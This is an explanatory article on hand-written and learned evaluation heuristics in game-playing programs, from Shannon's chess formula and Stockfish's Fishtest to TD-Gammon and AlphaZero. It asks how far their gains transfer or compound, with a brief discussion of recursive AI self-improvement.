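# Hand-Engineered Heuristics: How Far Their Gains Generalise and What That Implies for AI Self-Improvement

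## Heuristics, search and the two questions

In artificial intelligence, a heuristic is a rule or function that guides a search towards promising options without guaranteeing the best one. A chess program uses one to compare positions, and a route planner uses one to estimate the distance left on a partly built route. For most of the field's history, people wrote these rules from what they knew of the task. Such rules are hand-engineered, even if a machine later tunes the numbers in them. Many brought large gains on the tasks they were written for, but it is less clear how far those gains extend to other tasks. The answer bears on the much-debated idea that a system good enough at improving AI could keep improving itself.

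The word "heuristic" has long implied some breadth. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he wrote in 1960, Minsky applied it to any trick that makes problem-solving more efficient. He held that a successful heuristic program had to do well on a variety of problems, though it might fail on some, but he did not say how varied the problems had to be.

### Why search needs guidance

A program that can recognise a solution can, in principle, find it by trying every possibility, but there may be too many to try. In *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, Tromp (2025) estimates the figure in the title by sampling. He built a numbered list of about 8.7 × 10⁴⁵ candidate positions that is certain to include every legal one, drew two million of them at random, and worked out with collaborators that between five and six per cent could arise in a real game. A computer that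 examined a billion billion positions every second would need about a billion times the age of the universe to get through the legal ones.

Earlier estimates were much rougher. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams without promotion* (Gourion, 2021) gives Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate as about 4.63 × 10⁴². Shannon's formula left out captures and promoted pawns but included many impossible pawn formations. MathWorld's *Go* gives all 171 digits of the exact count for Go, about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions on the standard 19×19 board, and also credits that result to Tromp. The American Go Association (2016) puts the number of atoms in the universe at only 10⁸⁰.

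Even these numbers understate the job for a program that works through lines of play, because many different lines lead to the same position. Newell and Simon (1975) explain in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that if every position offers B moves, a tree D moves deep has B^D end points. An average chess position offers about 35 moves, which makes 1,225 end points after one move by each side, 1.5 million after two moves each and 1.8 billion after three. Minsky put the figure for whole games of chess at 10¹²⁰ and concluded that faster hardware alone would not be enough, because even a computer made of every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long.

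A heuristic adds some knowledge of where to look. Newell and Simon point out that this can only help if the solutions follow a pattern that the program can detect. If solutions are scattered at random, no search method does better than another except by luck. In an equation such as AX + B = CX + D, the pattern is so complete that a solver can go straight to the answer by subtracting CX and B from both sides and dividing by A − C. Chess has enough pattern for heuristics to help, but not enough for a program to go straight to the best move. A heuristic therefore relies on regularities in one kind of problem that other kinds may not have.

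### Looking ahead and scoring

Game programs usually combine search with an evaluation function, which gives a number estimating how good a position is for one side. The program looks a few moves ahead, scores the positions where it has to stop, and works back from those scores to choose a move. Shannon's early proposal for a chess evaluation function relied mainly on adding up the values of the pieces.

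The standard way to work back is minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves, Black has two replies to each, and the evaluation function scores the six resulting positions in pawns, with positive numbers good for White.

| White's move | Score after Black's reply 1 | Score after Black's reply 2 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −3 | +6 | −3 |
| C | 0 | +2 | 0 |

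Black will choose whichever reply is worst for White, so each move is worth the lower of its two scores. White then takes the move with the highest value, which is A. Move B leads to the best position in the table, but only if Black blunders. In a deeper tree, the program alternates between taking the minimum and the maximum until it gets back to the present position. The choice of move depends on the scores at the bottom of the tree. If the function rates a position at +1 because it doesn't account for an attack on the king, minimax carries that error up the tree.

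Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Once the program has scored A at +1 and found that Black can answer B with a position worth −3, it can drop B without scoring the other reply. It can drop C as soon as it finds the 0, so it scores four positions instead of six. When the program tries the strongest moves first, the number of end points falls to roughly the square root of the full count, from 1.5 million to a few thousand.

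Newell and Simon date the use of alpha-beta in chess programs to about 1958 and count it among the field's heuristics. Arthur Samuel, who wrote a pioneering checkers program, insisted in 1967 that it was "not a heuristic at all", just a simple algorithmic procedure (quoted in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Alpha-Beta*). By the definition used here, Samuel was right, because alpha-beta never changes the result of the search. But the rule that decides which moves to try first is a heuristic, and most of the reduction in search depends on it.

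### Measuring a gain

Developers of game programs generally state their progress in Elo points, after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised the scale. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts one half. Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give this formula for players with an established record. Equal players can each expect 0.5. For a gap of 250 points the exponent is −0.625, ten to that power is about 0.237, and 1 divided by 1.237 comes to about 0.81. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), works from a printed table and lists the same 0.81 for any gap between 246 and 256 points. Over 100 games the stronger side would take about 81 points, perhaps with 81 wins and 19 losses, perhaps with 62 wins and 38 draws.

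An Elo rating measures strength at one game against one pool of opponents. A 250-point gain at chess is therefore not a measure of improvement at Go, and gaining 250 points in a pool of weak programs is not the same achievement as gaining them among strong ones. The rating difference is also undefined when a player wins every game, so FIDE enters a notional 800 points in that case. Measuring an improvement therefore requires opponents of roughly similar strength, and the most convenient one is usually the previous version of the same program. A developer who plays the new version against the old, and keeps a change only if the score is high enough, is using the match as an acceptance test, which is the measurement that decides whether a proposed change stays.

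### What exactly might be general

A claim that a heuristic "generalises" may be about any of three things. The first is the finished heuristic, such as a particular table of chess piece values. The second is the method that produced it, such as adjusting the values a little, playing some games and keeping whichever values win more often. The third is the improver, which is the person, program or mixture of the two that applies the method and produces the next version of the system.

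Chess and Go show that a heuristic can fail to transfer between games even when the method for tuning it transfers easily. A chess program's piece count is useless in Go, where all stones are alike and players compete to surround territory. But the method of adjusting numbers according to results works in both games, because it needs only legal moves and a final score. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, a single training procedure that produced strong players of chess, shogi and Go, with a separate neural network for each game. The improvements came partly from the training program, which produced each new version of a network, and partly from the researchers who designed that program, which the networks could not have redesigned themselves.

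A method can carry over to a new domain without working equally well there. People also wrote evaluation functions for Go by hand, but for decades the resulting programs were far weaker, by human standards, than the chess programs of their day.

### Transfer and compounding

People who discuss AI progress often conflate two questions. The first is whether a gain on one task improves performance on another (transfer), and the second is whether a gain makes further gains easier to achieve (compounding).

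A tool can apply widely without its gains compounding. Alpha-beta works for any game in which two players take turns and can see the whole position, and it has been used in many. But searching a million trees with it leaves the procedure unchanged. Any improvements to it have come from people who studied it.

The reverse case is a narrow program that improves itself for a while and then stops. A chess program, for example, might tune the weights in its evaluation function by playing against itself. Each stronger version is a stronger opponent and exposes weaknesses that a weaker one would have missed, so early gains help produce later ones. But the program gets no better at Go or anything else. The underlying technique is hill-climbing, which Minsky described. The program tries small changes to its current weights, moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, and repeats until nothing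 nearby is better. This technique is attractive because the effort of finding the right direction grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Its best-known weakness is that the program can get stuck on a local peak, a set of weights that no small change improves, although a quite different set would be better.

Minsky thought another weakness was more serious. In hard problems, most small changes have no effect and a few have a very large one, so a program that takes small steps wanders with no slope to follow. Some tasks also have a ceiling on performance that no search technique can raise. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, cannot get better at the game by tuning itself.

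Answering one question does not settle the other, but the two are connected. A gain can compound only if it helps with the work of making further improvements. Either the improved task was already part of that work, or the gain must transfer to it. Skill at chess, for example, helps little or not at all in writing a better chess program, because playing chess is a small part of writing one. Programs that revise their own heuristics, of which Douglas Lenat's EURISKO is the most famous early example, aim directly at improving how improvements are made.

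According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives each new version of its model Claude some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. Faster training code is useful for building the next model, so this narrow skill is relevant to compounding even if it transfers to nothing else. It is harder to say how much it contributes, because people set both the goal and the measure of success in advance.

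### Good's argument

Compounding matters so much because of an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines. Good predicted that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, in a passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026).

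Good assumes transfer, because he defines the machine as better at everything. He leaves open whether the gains compound, since a machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new one would be or how hard the next improvement would be. If each redesign brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain from an endless series of redesigns would be only twice the first gain.

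Recursive self-improvement is the current name for the kind of process Good had in mind, in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet reached that point. A system could meet Anthropic's definition by building one successor after another with no human help, yet make less progress each time. A company can also speed up its research with AI without meeting the definition, because its staff still choose the direction.

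Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. At present, it is rarely a program on its own. At Anthropic, the improver was the company, with its models as a growing part of it. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, but it was still mostly people who chose which problems to work on and which results to trust.

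## Evaluation functions written by hand

People improved chess programs by hand for about seventy years and kept unusually good records of what they changed and how much stronger the programs became. Those records let us work out which methods were specific to chess and which could be used elsewhere.

### Shannon's formula

In a few games, a short calculation shows who is winning. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives the example of Nim, in which players take turns removing matches from piles. The calculation is to write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play. For example, piles of 1, 2 and 3 matches are 01, 10 and 11 in binary, with two ones in each column, so the player about to move loses.

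Chess has no known rule of this kind, and Shannon doubted that anyone would find one. He proposed an approximate score instead, built from maxims that chess players already used:

score = 200ΔK + 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3(ΔB + ΔN) + ΔP − 0.5(ΔD + ΔS + ΔI) + 0.1ΔM + …

Each Δ means White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P stand for kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of weak pawn: doubled (two on one file), backward (left behind by its neighbours) and isolated (no friendly pawn on either adjacent file). M is the number of legal moves. The king's weight of 200 outweighs everything else combined, so the program will give up anything to avoid checkmate. The dots stand for further terms, of which Shannon's appendix lists more than a dozen, including rooks on open files, pinned pieces and attacks on the squares around the king.

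In the exchange variation of the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5 a6 4.Bxc6 dxc6 5.O-O f6), White has traded a bishop for a knight and left Black with two pawns on the same file.

| Term | White | Black | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings | 1 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| Queens | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Rooks | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Bishops and knights | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Pawns | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
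| Weak pawns | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Legal moves | 23 | 33 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | | | | **−0.5** |

The formula puts Black half a pawn ahead. Chess players generally regard the position as about level, so the mobility term is probably too large here, because more than half of Black's moves belong to a queen and two bishops that happen to have open lines. Shannon himself called the weights 0.5 and 0.1 rough estimates, wanted experiments to settle the values, and granted that his maxims had only "a kind of statistical validity".

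He also warned that the formula makes sense only in quiet positions. Suppose White had taken the pawn on e5 with the knight instead of castling. A program that scored the position at once would count White a pawn ahead. But Black's queen can then move to d4, where it attacks both the knight and the pawn on e4, and Black wins the pawn back. To handle such cases, Shannon added a second function that checks whether any piece is attacked by a less valuable piece or by more pieces than defend it. The search continues until it reaches a quiet position or a maximum depth. A third function selects the moves worth exploring and rates checks and captures highly.

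Shannon's machine could not learn from its mistakes. He considered adding a higher-level program that would vary the weights and keep those that won most often, but thought the methods he knew of were impractical. Samuel soon made a version of the idea work in checkers, but people kept writing the terms by hand in chess.

### Thousands of terms

Strong players use subtle concepts, and Slater (1950) pointed out in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility* that a programmer must first reduce these to their simplest form. Much of the later work consisted of restoring the subtlety by adding terms to the evaluation function one at a time.

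Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took hand-written evaluation furthest in hardware. In a 2002 paper, its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described an evaluation function with roughly 8,000 features. Many were as simple as a particular kind of piece on a particular square, while others described elaborate patterns. According to slides from Hot Chips, a chip design conference, the team aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books, then add terms for every known weakness of computer players. The engineers also left connections for external reprogrammable chips so that they could patch any new weakness that appeared.

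The machine held 480 of these chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. The chips could only play chess, but the computers around them were general-purpose. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that NASA used the same IBM technology on its Pathfinder mission to Mars.

Stockfish, a free program that volunteers develop in the open, also used a hand-written evaluation, implemented in ordinary software. This evaluation, now usually called "classical", covered material, pawn structure, king safety, threats, passed pawns and control of space. It also refined Shannon's terms. For example, Shannon counted every legal move, but Stockfish's mobility term excluded squares guarded by an enemy pawn, since a piece that moves there usually gets captured.

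Another refinement dealt with the stages of the game. An exposed king is a liability while the queens are on the board and often an asset once they have gone. Shannon suggested separate programs for the opening, middlegame and endgame, but a program that switches abruptly can misjudge the positions in between. The Chess Programming Wiki catalogues the usual solution, which is to give each term a middlegame value m and an endgame value e and blend them:

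value = w × m + (1 − w) × e

The weight w falls from 1 to 0 as pieces leave the board. A term worth 0.6 pawns in the middlegame and 0.1 in the endgame is therefore worth 0.35 when w is 0.5.

### How a change earned its place

A new evaluation term can be accurate and still make the program weaker, because computing it takes time that the search could have used. Stockfish's *Useful data*, the developers' page of measurements, puts a one per cent speed gain at about 2.1 Elo in fast games and 1.4 in slower ones. A term that slows the program by one per cent is therefore worth adding only if it improves the evaluation enough to gain at least that much Elo.

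Expert judgement is too coarse to detect such small effects. Since early 2013, Stockfish's developers have relied on Fishtest, which distributes test games to volunteers' computers. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a developer submits a patch, and each volunteer's machine downloads and compiles the current and patched programs, plays them against each other from a set of openings, and sends back the results. The Chess Programming Wiki reports that the system had 1,130 testers and 162 developers by June 2018.

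A gain of one Elo point raises the expected score only from 50 to about 50.14 per cent, so the server needs many games to detect it. A test of 20,000 games has an error of about ±3 Elo. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so reducing it to ±1 Elo takes about 180,000 games.

To avoid wasting games on obvious cases, Fishtest uses a sequential test, which Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* sets out. The developers choose two possible gains, e₀ and e₁, such as −0.5 and +1.5 Elo. As results arrive, the server calculates

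LLR = log [ probability of the results if the gain is e₁ / probability of the results if the gain is e₀ ]

With a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, the test accepts the patch when the ratio inside the brackets reaches about 19 to 1 and rejects it when the ratio falls to 1 to 19. A patch whose true gain lies midway between the two values, at half an Elo point, has an even chance of passing.

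Stockfish's *Creating my first test* explains that patches that pass in fast games are then tested in slower ones. Some gains do depend on the time allowed. According to a change note in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20200110-0231* (2020), the value of abandoning moves that look hopeless early on varied considerably with the time allowed, while the value of looking further into a move that stands out as the only good one did not.

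Fishtest can also tune weights automatically, using a method called SPSA. It nudges many weights at once in random directions, plays the two resulting versions against each other and shifts the weights towards the winner. This is close to what Shannon had in mind, but people still proposed and chose the terms being weighted.

The cycle produced steady gains. *Useful data* reports that Stockfish 11, the last major release with a purely hand-written evaluation, is 207 to 242 Elo stronger than Stockfish 7, depending on the set of openings. The two releases were four years apart.

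However, testing an engine against its own earlier versions tends to overstate its improvement. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports a difference of 631 Elo between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 in the project's own tests, but only 379 on a public list that rates many different engines. Test conditions may explain some of that gap, but part of the measured improvement seems to be skill at beating similar engines, which does not transfer to other opponents even within chess.

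### Hardware, search and evaluation

Faster computers would have made chess programs stronger even if nobody had improved the software. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) collected four decades of ratings and found that chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year. She attributed roughly half of that gain to hardware but stressed that the estimates were very noisy.

Thompson and colleagues credit hardware with much more. Among programs from 1957 to 2019, they found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. Deep Blue's team had used a similar figure, 200 points, when planning their machine. Computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in strength. But software improved over the same years, and because the fit used computing power alone, that share includes any software gains that coincided with faster hardware.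 The 88 per cent is therefore better read as an upper estimate.

Running programs on hardware from a different era measures the value of better software more directly. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, which had a hand-written evaluation, until it played at Kasparov's level. That speed matched a home computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play at that level in 1997. Hippke estimated that the better software was worth two to three orders of magnitude of computing power.

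In the 2021 experiment, Hippke instead gave an old program more time. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the computing power to match Stockfish 13, but good home processors became only about 8 times faster in the eight years between the two versions. An eightfold increase in computing power closed 189 points of the gap, which was half the gap on the public list and 30 per cent of it in the project's own tests. Software would then account for 50 to 70 per cent of the progress. However, the experiment used only fast games, and part of the software share did not come from hand-written code because Stockfish 13 already had a neural evaluation.

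The software gain measured on old hardware need not match the gain measured on new hardware, and Christiano (2021) explains why in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Developers tune a program for the machines of their day, so some progress comes from software that is better on any machine and some from software that suits bigger computers. In Christiano's made-up example, a new program beats an old one with 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware to compete. The software gain is then a factor of 100 measured on the old hardware and 10,000 measured on the new. A follow-up posted with *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* rejects a fixed percentage for software's share of progress. Each addition of computing power brings less than the one before, so software's share grows with the length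 of the period.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of evaluation from that of search, since new versions usually change both. The limited evidence suggests that search rules mattered a great deal. According to the January 2020 change note, one rule, which skips unpromising moves near the end of the search, is worth about 200 Elo, nearly as much as Stockfish gained in the four years from version 7 to version 11.

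Such figures cannot be added up to explain a program's strength, because each measures the loss from removing one part while the rest stays in place. Tables of solved endgames, for instance, added 14 to 17 Elo to Stockfish versions 6 to 11 but less than 3 to version 15, which evaluated endgames more accurately without them than earlier versions had.

### Diminishing returns to depth

In the 1970s Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, ran matches between versions of it that differed only in search depth. Grace reports that each extra level of depth added about 200 Elo up to a rating of around 2,000, and less after that. Stockfish's developers have run the same kind of match at much greater depths.

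| Depths compared | Elo gain | Gain adjusted for draws |
|---|---|---|
| 8 against 7 | 191 | 263 |
| 10 against 9 | 162 | 278 |
| 12 against 11 | 89 | 161 |
| 15 against 14 | 67 | 134 |
| 18 against 17 | 52 | 105 |

The deeper searcher takes about 75 per cent of the points at depth 8 and about 57 per cent at depth 18. Stronger players draw more often, which compresses Elo differences, so some of this decline could be an effect of the scale. Normalised Elo, in the last column, corrects for the narrower spread of results when draws are common. It also falls, but less steeply, so draws explain only part of the decline.

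The computation a chess program needs grows exponentially with search depth, while each extra level brings a smaller benefit. Grace cites an estimate that a program of the Belle era needed about six times the speed to search one level deeper. Stockfish 11 examined 9,568 positions to reach depth 8 and about 1.3 million to reach depth 18, an increase of only 1.6 times per level. Hand-written pruning rules account for most of the difference, although a modern level is also a less complete search because the program skips so many moves.

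Whether this counts as slowing down depends on the measure. Grace notes that if a chess program's speed keeps doubling, the number of positions it examines rises exponentially, while its Elo rating rises roughly linearly. She suggests that the useful measure of output for self-improvement is probably the one also used for the inputs.

### Go and the random play-out

Handwritten evaluation functions worked poorly in Go. After one move by each side, a chess game can be in 400 positions and a Go game in about 130,000. Go positions are also hard to evaluate, because the value of a stone depends on whether its group will survive, and that may take dozens of moves to settle. Functions that estimated territory, influence and the safety of groups often gave wrong evaluations of positions that an amateur could assess at a glance.

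The Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, shows how far Go programs were behind human players. The winning programs played strong players in their early teens and started with extra stones on the board as a handicap. In Grace's records, the handicap a program needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not fall in three others. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go.

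Go programs improved when programmers gave up on the hand-written score. Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in his program Crazy Stone in 2006, estimates the value of a position by playing it out to the end many times with random or nearly random moves. At the end of a Go game almost every point belongs to one side, so the program can determine the winner by counting. A position from which White wins 60 per cent of the play-outs is probably good for White.

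The program also keeps a tree of the moves it has tried and uses the results so far to decide where to spend its next play-out. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published the same year, picks the move with the highest value of

wins / n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of play-outs for that move, N is the total for all the moves from that position, and c sets how much the program explores. Take c = 1 and N = 100. A move with 36 wins from 60 play-outs scores 0.60 + 0.28 = 0.88, while one with 4 wins from 10 scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08. The program tries the second move next, because ten games are too few to dismiss it. As the results accumulate, the second term shrinks and most play-outs go to the moves that win.

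This procedure does not refer to territory or groups. It needs only the rules and a final result, far less than Shannon's method requires. However, it does not suit every game. Random play gives a chess program very little information, because one careless move can lose the game at once. Shannon usually checkmated a random opponent in four or five moves.

Developers also gradually reintroduced hand-written knowledge. Grace describes a 2008 comparison in which the Go program MoGo played about as well with 64 play-outs a move as another program, FatMan, did with 1,024. MoGo's developers had written small patterns of stones to make its play-outs more sensible, and these patterns probably account for some of the sixteenfold difference in play-outs.

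Further progress in Go resembled progress in chess. Doubling the number of play-outs added around 100 Elo in the middle of the range and less at the top. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 Elo in Go, almost exactly the same as in chess. Zen, one of the strongest programs, improved by nearly one amateur master grade a year between 2009 and 2013. Go programs were still much weaker than the best professionals when neural networks arrived.

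### What could leave the chessboard

Evaluation terms for piece values, pawn structure and king safety passed easily from one chess program to another. Robert Houdart, whose engine Houdini led the ratings in 2013, credited open-source rivals with many of its search and evaluation techniques. These terms did not transfer outside chess because the features they measured exist only in the game.

Only some pruning rules carry over from chess to other games unchanged. Alpha-beta works in other two-player games as it is, and operations researchers developed a similar method, branch and bound, for planning problems around 1960. But Stockfish gained much of its strength from riskier rules, which skip a move when its likely score falls short by a certain margin. Developers set those margins by testing them in chess, and another game would need new ones.

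Caching transfers between games more easily than a handwritten evaluation function does. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, so a program can store the result of searching a position and reuse it when the position recurs. In Stockfish's tests, cutting the cache from 256 megabytes to 1 megabyte lowered its rating by about 95 Elo in slower games. Chess programs usually index the cache with a method published in 1970 by Albert Zobrist, who had written a Go program. The method works for any game whose positions consist of pieces on squares, and Go programs use it too.

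Match testing is the easiest part of the craft to apply elsewhere, because it depends only on a program's results and not on how the program works. The Chess Programming Wiki lists OpenBench, a framework that offers the same kind of distributed sequential testing to chess engines in general. Abraham Wald developed sequential testing during the Second World War to inspect munitions with fewer samples. Match testing requires a reliable measure of success that is easy to obtain, such as a game's final score, and many other tasks lack one.

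Shannon hoped that chess would serve as a "wedge" for more important problems, including circuit design, telephone routing and translation. His formula for scoring chess positions was no use for any of them. Programs for those problems could still generate options, score them and search further where the scores looked promising, but people had to write a new scoring formula for each problem.

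## Evaluation functions learned from data and self-play

Game programs came to learn their evaluation functions in stages. Samuel's checkers program learned the weights for scoring terms that he had written himself. Later programs took only the board position as input and learned their own features, and by 2017 the strongest Go program learned without using any human games.

### Samuel's checkers program

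*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) showed that a checkers program could adjust its own weights, which Shannon had thought impractical for a chess program. After eight to ten hours of play, the program was better at checkers than Samuel was.

Samuel wrote 38 scoring terms, plus a fixed term for being ahead in pieces. The program used 16 of them at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve. After each move, it compared its formula's score for the position one move earlier with the score it now got by searching ahead. Search makes up for some of a formula's errors, so the second score was usually more reliable. If the second score was higher, the formula had scored the earlier position too low, and the program gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it. If a term repeatedly proved the least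 useful for making these corrections, the program replaced it with one from the reserve.

For self-play, Samuel set up two players. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After Alpha had failed three times, the program set its largest weight to zero to move it away from a local maximum. This early acceptance test was noisy because Alpha sometimes won by luck, so Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. He also introduced new terms more slowly. Alpha won 16 and lost 12 of the first 28 games. In a second series of 28, after the changes, it won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Some fairly good amateurs who played the first version found it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner.

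Samuel did not let the program change the piece-count term in its evaluation function. If the term's sign had been reversed, the program would only have become better at giving its pieces away. Without the term, the program might have settled on a formula unrelated to good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number never changes, so the scores before and after a move would always have agreed.

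Samuel's checkers program could choose among the evaluation terms he gave it but could not invent new ones, and he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so. He had also considered a randomly connected network that learned from reward and punishment, which he thought should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He chose the organised, hand-designed program because it was feasible in 1959, and accepted that each new application would need reprogramming. Eight years later, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* replaced the weighted sum of terms with a table technique that Samuel thought much superior, but the program still could not outplay checkers masters.

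### TD-Gammon

Neural networks had their first major success in a board game with backgammon. The dice can fall in 21 ways, each allowing about 20 moves, so a program faces several hundred possibilities at every turn. It cannot search far ahead and therefore has to evaluate positions well. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, starting from random weights.

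The network takes in the number of pieces on each point of the board and estimates the outcome of the game. After each move, the program adjusts the network's weights w by the temporal-difference rule:

change in w = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The gradient ∇Yₖ gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at step k. Suppose the network puts White's chance of winning at 50 per cent at one step and 60 per cent at the next. The difference of 0.1 suggests that the earlier estimate was too low, so the program raises it slightly. It also corrects the estimates before that one, multiplying the correction by λ for each step back. If λ is 0.7, the estimate three steps further back gets 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, of the full correction. At the end of the game,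 the actual result replaces the next estimate.

Samuel's program also compared successive scores, but only the piece count linked those scores to winning. TD-Gammon linked its scores to winning through the final result of each game, and information from these results spread back to earlier positions over many games.

Tesauro trained a network with 40 hidden units on 200,000 games, using only the bare position as input, and it played about as well as his previous program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from expert games with the help of hand-crafted inputs and had won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. Tesauro found patterns in the new network's weights that resembled features a human engineer might have written. Learning could therefore produce features as well as weight them, which Samuel's program could not do.

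But for the strongest versions, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-crafted inputs to the bare position. The first of these, TD-Gammon 1.0, was far stronger than any earlier program. It lost 13 points over 51 games against world-class players in 1991. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session with the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The later versions also had more training and looked further ahead, so the added inputs explain only part of the improvement.

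Tesauro suspected that backgammon was unusually easy to learn from self-play. The dice force a program to try a wide variety of positions and ensure that even random players eventually finish a game. A small change in position also usually changes the chance of winning only slightly. In chess and Go, by contrast, moving one piece can turn a win into a loss, and a self-playing program may explore only a narrow range of positions.

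Chess proved harder. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that an early program, NeuroChess, won only 13 per cent of its games against GnuChess. Later programs with learned evaluation functions reached master strength or better but still could not compete with the best hand-written functions, which ran much faster.

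### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned first from human games. One network suggested moves and another predicted the winner. The program also used some hand-engineered inputs and random play-outs. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced a successor that used no human games, hand-engineered inputs or play-outs.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs. For any position, it gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, set out the training loop:

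1. The program searches from the current position with 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows the moves with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found beneath a move so far and U is proportional to p / (1 + n), with n the number of earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once.
2. The program chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited each one. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
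3. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to the search's choices, π, and v moves closer to the actual result, z.
4. The improved network guides the next round of games.

This is the Monte Carlo tree search of earlier Go programs with two substitutions. The network's estimate replaces the random play-out, and its move probabilities direct the exploration. The third step reduces the quantity

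loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

in which θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term discourages large ones. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the search spends 20, 70 and 10 per cent of its visits on them. The middle term is then about 1.14. It would fall to 0.80, its lowest possible value, if the network's probabilities matched the search exactly. If the network also put the outcome at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

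The loop works because search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training teaches the network to choose those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better suggestions. The search procedure stayed the same throughout. In the finished program, the network had a rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search, so in each round of training it could learn from a much stronger player than itself.

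After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days then beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 to 11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from humans, working out ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only late in its training.

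### AlphaZero

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, with as few changes as possible. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Chess and shogi lack this symmetry, so Silver and colleagues stopped relying on it. They also allowed for draws. AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best player only when a new one won 55 per cent of their games, but AlphaZero updated one network continually without such a test.

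The researchers used the same algorithm and nearly the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. Each trained network then played 100 games against a strong program.

| Game | Training time | Training games | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish 8 | 28 | 72 | 0 |
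| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

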